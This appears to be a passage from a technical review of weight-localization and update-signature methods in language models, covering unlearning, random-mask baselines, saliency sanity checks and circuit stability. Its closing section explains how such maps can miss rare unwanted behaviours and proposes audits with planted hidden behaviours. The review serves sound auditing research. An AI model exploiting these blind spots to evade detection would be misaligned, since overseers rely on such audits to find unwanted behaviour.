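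They first trained each model on the authors it should remember. They then trained it on the authors it should later forget, changing only a random 10% of the output weight vectors in the feed-forward layers. Finally, they made the model unlearn those authors by changing either the same 10% or a different random 10%. The table shows a score for the trade-off between forgetting and remembering over the whole unlearning run, where higher is better.

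| Unlearning method | Llama, true location | Llama, random location | OLMo, true location | OLMo, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The true location did better in four of the eight comparisons and the random location in the other four. None of the differences was statistically significant. Five random seeds per comparison are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the averages never differed by more than 0.007.

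This may be because these methods train on the model's answers, which many different changes can affect. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained the model to match the internal outputs of a version never trained on information about the authors to be forgotten. The random location still worked about as well as the true one. This is strong evidence that changing weights other than those that learned the information can also suppress it.

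*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar result for image networks. Masks chosen by a gradient-based score and random masks of the same size gave equivalent results on CIFAR-10, with an average difference of 0.6 percentage points in how well a forgotten class could be recovered. The chosen masks also overlapped with independent random masks only as much as chance predicts, but this is true of any mask, so it isn't further evidence against the score.

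*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) suggests that localization helps more with factual knowledge in feed-forward layers, whose circuits shift less during training, than with skills that depend on attention. That can't be the whole explanation, since Lee and colleagues planted facts in feed-forward layers and found no benefit.

### Location and lasting removal

Lee and colleagues did not test whether the forgotten information would come back after more training. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, and the choice of location mattered in their experiments. They edited facts about which sports athletes play, using two Gemma models and Llama 3 8B.

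They looked for the feed-forward layers where the model first retrieves an athlete's sport. To find these layers, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activations, then chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They compared these layers with parts of the model found by causal tracing and attribution patching, with random parts, and with the whole model.

The researchers trained the selected parts of the model to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. When asked about the same athletes in a multiple-choice format, models edited in the retrieval layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered about 20% of the forgotten information after edits to the retrieval layers,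 but up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing.

Guo and colleagues explain the difference by separating where a model retrieves a fact from where it turns the fact into an answer. Suppose early layers retrieve "basketball", one later part uses it to complete sentences, and another uses it to answer multiple-choice questions. Editing only the sentence-completion part would change the completed sentence but not the multiple-choice answer. After edits guided by causal tracing, their classifiers could still recover the original sport from early layers almost perfectly, which supports this account.

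The evidence for lasting removal is limited to one task. When Guo and colleagues changed the answers for every athlete in a sport, edits to most locations worked about equally well. On a more varied set of facts, edits to the retrieval layers again held up better in multiple-choice questions, but retraining recovered almost nothing, whichever location was edited. Finding the retrieval layers also took manual analysis, which differed between the two datasets.

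These results are compatible with those of Hase and Lee if suppressing an answer is a different problem from removing the underlying information. Changing weights in many different locations may suppress an answer, but lasting removal may require changing the place where the model retrieves the information. One could test this directly with Lee and colleagues' models by unlearning in either the true location or a random one, retraining each model on half of the authors it was made to forget, and measuring how much it recovers about the rest.

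## What should a signature pass before it guides a decision?

A signature should at least beat random selections with the same number of weights per layer, and it should change when the task changes. Any further tests depend on the decision. If the goal is to save computation, good results on new inputs are enough. A claim that a model has lost an ability requires experiments on the weights and tests in which researchers know the right answer.

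The table lists six tests, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Test | Extra work | What failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Beat random masks, shuffled copies and simple scores | Evaluations only | The choice of individual weights adds nothing |
| Change when the training task changes | One or more extra fine-tuning runs | The map describes the model or the training setup instead of the task |
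| Stay similar across seeds, data samples, learning rates and optimizers | Several extra runs | One run's map can't support a general claim about the task |
| Predict what resetting weights does on new inputs | Many evaluations on several tasks | The marked weights don't carry the behaviour, or they carry much else too |
| Recover planted locations | Training a model for the purpose | The method misses weights that hold the information |
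| Improve the actual decision | Depends on the use | The map isn't worth using, even if it is correct |

### Random masks, shuffled copies and simple scores

A plain random mask is too weak a baseline, because a score that selects most of its weights from the right layers will beat it even if its choices within each layer are arbitrary. *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) therefore proposes shuffling the mask within each layer, which changes which weights are selected but keeps the number per layer the same.

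Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, applied this test to four ways of pruning a network before training, including SNIP, which uses gradient × weight. All four had beaten plain random pruning, yet shuffling their masks left accuracy unchanged or improved it. The scores were useful only for setting how many weights to keep in each layer. When networks were pruned by weight size after training, accuracy did depend on which weights were kept. A newer method for early pruning also passes the test, according to *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025). On a small image network, its masks did better than shuffled copies and than masks that kept the lowest-scoring weights, especially when few weights remained.

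Random baselines for fine-tuning signatures need closer matching, because updates often form stripes along rows or columns. Suppose two masks each contain 1% of a matrix's weights, all within the same 10% of its rows. Each mask then contains 10% of the weights in those rows, so the two would share about 10% of their weights even if their positions within the rows were random. Masks scattered randomly over the whole matrix would share only about 1%, so using them as the baseline would make the overlap look ten times as large as chance. The baseline should therefore also match the number of weights in each row and column, and the distribution of weight sizes if rounding affects the mask.

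Weight change |Δ| and weight size |w| are the obvious baselines, since anyone with the original and fine-tuned models can compute them. If U does no better than |Δ|, there is no reason to save optimizer records. But |Δ| is a fairly weak guide to sensitivity. Shiromani multiplied each squared weight change by the Fisher diagonal and compared the total with that of random changes of the same overall size in each matrix. After supervised fine-tuning, the real total was only 1.2 to 1.3 times the random one. After DPO, it was 0.8 to 5.3 times the random one. Rounding may explain part of the higher values, since setting more of the small changes to zero in one model raised the ratio from 2.2 to 5.3.

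Shiromani also found that training without a 32-bit copy of the weights made large updates coincide with sensitive weights, while training with one did not. Agreement between |Δ| and the Fisher diagonal can therefore come from the number format.

Another useful control is to randomize the signs of the weight changes while keeping their sizes. In the DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B, the actual changes affected the model's predictions about 1,000 times as much as the randomized ones, measured by KL divergence. A map of |Δ| would be identical for both, so it can't distinguish an effective update from a nearly useless one.

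### How much better than chance?

Two random masks of density d share a fraction d of their weights on average. Many studies instead report the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. For random masks of equal density d, the index is about d/(2 − d). For densities p and q, Zhu and colleagues use pq/(p + q − pq). The two measures can differ a lot, since two masks of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.5 share two thirds of their weights.

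In a large matrix, even a trivial overlap can be statistically significant. A random 1% mask of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains about 168,000 weights, and two such masks should share about 1,678, with a standard deviation of 41. If they shared 1.1% of their weights instead of 1%, the difference would be more than four standard deviations but far too small to matter for most purposes. Researchers should report the size of an overlap as well as whether chance could explain it.

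To test a mask's effect, for example how much accuracy falls after resetting its weights, one can compare it with many matched random masks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the standard formula for the p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if the mask were no better than random:

p = (1 + number of random masks that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random masks)

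With 99 random masks, p can't be lower than 0.01. With 19, it can't be lower than 0.05.

Trying many layers and densities makes a lucky result likely. Testing 32 layers at five densities gives 160 comparisons, of which about eight would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by 160, which lowers the limit to about 0.0003 and requires at least 3,199 random masks. It takes less work to choose the layer and density on one set of questions and test only that choice on another. Another option is to search all 160 settings for the signature and for each of 99 random masks, then compare the signature's best result with theirs.

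The paper's title comes from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotion, because the researchers had not corrected for the number of comparisons.

Correction alone isn't always enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also reports training simple classifiers on the activations of each layer of BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer. But they weren't significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on activations from 100 copies of BERT with random weights, so the apparent discovery depended on using guessing as the baseline.

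### Does the map change when it should?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested methods that mark which pixels of an image most affect a classifier's answer. They replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. The maps should change under this test, because a classifier with random weights has learned nothing. Maps based on plain gradients did change, but maps from two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, barely did.

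"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" trained classifiers on images with shuffled labels, so the classifiers could only memorize the answers. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the digit in an image, which looked like a sensible explanation. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced similar pictures. A map's plausible appearance is therefore poor evidence that the map is right.

A score that multiplies two quantities can look meaningful because of only one of them. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights, gradient × input maps lost their pattern of positive and negative values, but the sizes of the values still traced the object because the input had not changed.

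Gradient × weight has the same problem. Suppose the logarithms of |g| and |w| are independent and have equal variance. If we shuffle all the gradients, the logarithms of the old and new scores still have a correlation of 0.5, because the weights are the same. A score such as Δ²v should therefore have two controls, one that shuffles v within each matrix and one that shuffles Δ.

For a language model, one can apply the same idea to the training data or to the starting weights.

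- Pair each question with the answer to a different one. The model sees the same text but can't learn how the answers follow from the questions.
- Fine-tune on an unrelated task with the same number of steps and the same settings.
- Shuffle the pretrained weights within each matrix before fine-tuning. Any pattern that remains can't depend on what the model learned in pretraining.

If the map stays the same under the first two controls, it isn't a map of the task, though it may still describe the starting model correctly. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) suggests this can happen. It compares models trained by reinforcement learning in different domains from the same starting model. About 30% of the weights changed in each model, and the sets of changed weights overlapped far more than random sets of the same size would. As in the earlier comparisons of reinforcement learning runs, weight size might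 explain some of this overlap.

The best test compares the overlap between runs on the same task with the overlap between runs on different tasks. Five seeds for each of two tasks give 20 same-task pairs and 25 different-task pairs. A permutation test then divides the ten runs into two groups of five in every possible way and counts how often the overlap within groups exceeds the overlap between groups by at least as much as it does for the real tasks. There are 126 ways to divide the runs, so the lowest possible p-value is about 0.008. With three seeds per task there are only ten ways, so even perfect separation gives a p-value of 0.1.

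The control task has to differ enough from the target task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of Adebayo's test depends on the images. Guided BackProp and plain gradients both passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. If an image has just one object, almost any method will highlight it. Similarly, maps for two kinds of arithmetic could be nearly identical because both tasks need the same weights.

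### Is the map stable?

No large study seems to have measured how much update signatures vary between runs, but *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) reports this for circuits. The researchers searched for circuits 100 times, each time on a new sample drawn with replacement from the same examples. Pairs of circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 across three models and three tasks, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections.

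The researchers' choices also affected which circuit the method found. For one task in a Llama model with 1 billion weights, changing how the method combined scores and replaced activations reduced the circuit from 28 connections to 10. Three of those 10 were also in the larger circuit and seven were new, giving a Jaccard index of 0.086. Méloux and colleagues describe this as almost no overlap, which is somewhat too harsh given the three shared connections and the difference in size, which alone limited the index to at most 0.36.

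Some of this variation is real. In GPT-2 small, the measured effect of a connection varied between prompts by about half its average. Fast gradient estimates made the variation larger than the average. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the variation added by the estimates. The usual method averages the gradient over equal steps between two inputs, while theirs gives more weight to gradients where the activation changes more. Circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts then overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

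A better estimate can't remove differences caused by wording. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small used two groups of circuits to match verbs with their subjects, depending on the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Méloux and colleagues found that rephrasing had a smaller effect, with a Jaccard index of 0.80, but they averaged scores over many prompts, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. A signature from fine-tuning also averages over examples, so one made from data in a single fixed format may not apply to the same skill in another format.

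Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 samples before it is called stable. Two masks of equal size with an index of 0.8 share about 89% of their weights. Fine-tuning a large model 100 times is rarely practical, but a single run can provide a first check. The optimizer could keep two averages of U and alternate which one it updates every 100 steps, so that they share few gradients. If the top 1% of weights differ greatly between the two averages, noise or changes during training have a large effect on the mask, and further runs are unlikely to agree.

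Varying the recipe is also worthwhile, because results that are stable under one recipe may not hold under another. Shiromani repeated a released DPO run twice with the data in a different order. The total size of the weight change was within 1% of the released model's, and its effect on predictions, relative to random changes of equal size, was within 4%. With a simpler DPO recipe from the same starting model, that relative effect was about five to six times smaller. These figures describe whole updates, so the masks might vary more or less.

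Stability doesn't make a map correct. A score that always chose the first 1% of the weights would be perfectly stable.

### Predicting interventions

The most direct check of a map is to reset weights and measure the increase in loss on inputs that were not used to make the map. A single mask provides only one comparison. Dividing the weights into, say, 100 groups with different average scores, resetting each group in turn, and correlating the scores with the increases in loss is more informative. If the map were useless, the correlation would usually fall between −0.2 and 0.2. The groups should have the same total squared change, since undoing larger changes may raise the loss more regardless of which weights they are in.

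Control tasks show whether the effect is specific to one task. Suppose resetting the mathematics mask lowers the mathematics score by 20 points and the coding score by 5. This could happen because mathematics is easier to disrupt. But if resetting a coding mask of the same size lowers the mathematics score by 5 points and the coding score by 20, mathematics being easier to disrupt can't explain both results.

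Interventions can miss important weights when any one of several sets is enough for a skill. Models with information planted in known weights, such as the LACUNA models of Boglioni and colleagues, help because researchers can check whether a signature finds those weights. Failing this test is a strong warning against relying on the signature, though models may store natural skills differently.

### How to test the map behind EDIT

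EDIT saved steps on every benchmark, but Hsieh and colleagues didn't test whether the map u was responsible. They would need the following controls.

| Control | Result that supports the map | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace u with a vector of ones or a shuffled copy of u | u gives higher accuracy for the same number of steps | The substitutes do equally well |
| Take u from a run with mismatched answers or an unrelated task | The reasoning u does better | The other u does equally well |
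| Compare u across five seeds for each of two tasks | Runs on the same task agree more | Runs agree equally whatever the task |
| Reset the marked rows of the adapter | Reasoning suffers more than from matched random rows, and other tasks suffer less | Random rows have the same effect |
| Plant reasoning and another skill in separate rows, then train briefly on reasoning with all rows free | u from the last stage ranks the reasoning rows higher | It ranks both sets equally |
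| Compare with shorter runs and with rules that use only predictions | EDIT is more accurate for the same number of steps | A simpler rule does equally well |

The last comparison tests whether EDIT is useful. A poor result there would count against using it, though not necessarily against the map.

A useful first check is how much u's entries vary, which can be computed without new model runs. Let c be the standard deviation of the entries divided by their average. The cosine between u and a vector of ones is then 1/√(1 + c²), and the cosine between u and a shuffled copy averages 1/(1 + c²). If c is 0.06, as it would be if Ū were pure noise, replacing u with ones can change a token's cosine by at most 0.06. Even EDIT's lowest threshold, 0.025, corresponds to shifts of about 0.2, so the stopping times would hardly differ. If c is closer to 1, the vector of ones and the shuffled copy differ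 enough from u for a meaningful test.

One full run of the model is also enough to test many vectors on the first block. EDIT doesn't change what the model generates until it ends that block, so the activations saved from the run are enough to calculate when any vector would have ended it. If 99 shuffled copies of u would end the block at nearly the same step as the real one, the map has little influence on when the block ends. Later blocks need new runs because their text depends on when earlier blocks ended.

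The accuracy comparison needs more puzzles than the original test probably used. Suppose two stopping rules give different results on 10% of puzzles. With 256 puzzles, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2 points. With 2,560 puzzles, it falls to about 0.6 points. A test that large is feasible because programs can generate Countdown puzzles. Every rule should also get the same tuning. Hsieh and colleagues had 24 combinations of thresholds to choose from, so each substitute for u should be tried with the same 24.

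Resetting a row is easy here, because setting that row of the adapter's B matrix to zero undoes exactly what fine-tuning did to the corresponding output. Rows with high scores tend to have changed most, so the matched baseline should contain enough random rows to reach the same total squared change.

Benchmark accuracy may be too coarse for this reset test. Fine-tuning raised the model's GSM8K score by only 1.2 to 1.7 points and lowered its MATH500 score by 0.6 to 2.0 points, so there is little improvement to trace to particular rows. The loss on held-out reasoning solutions would probably be more sensitive.

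Hsieh and colleagues offer some evidence that the map depends on the task. They plot update patterns for astrophysics and molecular biology, and interpret the different peaks as specialized reasoning pathways. Without repeated runs for each subject, we can't tell whether the peaks differ more between subjects than between random seeds.

### How much evidence does each use need?

The evidence should match the harm that a wrong map could do.

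| Use | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Stopping generation early or merging models | Better results on new inputs than simpler methods with equal tuning |
| Pruning or freezing weights | The same, plus tests of abilities that the scoring data may not cover |
| Claiming to have removed a capability | Interventions with control tasks, planted information, rephrased questions and attempts to retrain the capability |
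| Claiming that a model is free of an unwanted behaviour | Direct tests of behaviour, interventions, and a known detection rate on models with planted behaviours |

If a merged model does well on a broad set of new tests, it matters little whether the score used for merging found the true location of a skill or whether anyone correctly explains why it works. Li and colleagues judged Adam's v by its results alone.

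Claims that something is absent are much harder to support, because they depend on the weights a map leaves out. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked for circuits in GPT-2 that complete sentences with the right person's name. After finding one, the researchers searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit answered every test question correctly.

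Each circuit also seemed necessary. Removing either one and keeping everything else reduced accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing between two names. An auditor who had found only the first circuit could have shown that it was both sufficient and necessary, while leaving 93% of the second unmarked. The search may have found combinations that the model doesn't normally use, but the result shows that an unmarked part isn't necessarily irrelevant.

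Signatures can also miss rare behaviours. Suppose the examples that teach an unwanted behaviour appear in one batch out of 1,000. A weight that receives a gradient only from those examples would have an average U of about 0.03, the same as the typical noise over a run of 1,000 steps. If other examples also affect the weight, the signal may be even harder to find. A map with no unusual features is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't learn an unwanted behaviour.

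To support a claim of absence, researchers need to know how often their method misses a behaviour that is present. They could fine-tune a set of models with different hidden behaviours, mix in models without any, and give them to auditors who don't know which is which. If the auditors found the behaviour in all 30 affected models, the true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 affected models with no misses. Even then, the result would apply only to behaviours that resemble the planted ones in kind, strength and rarity.
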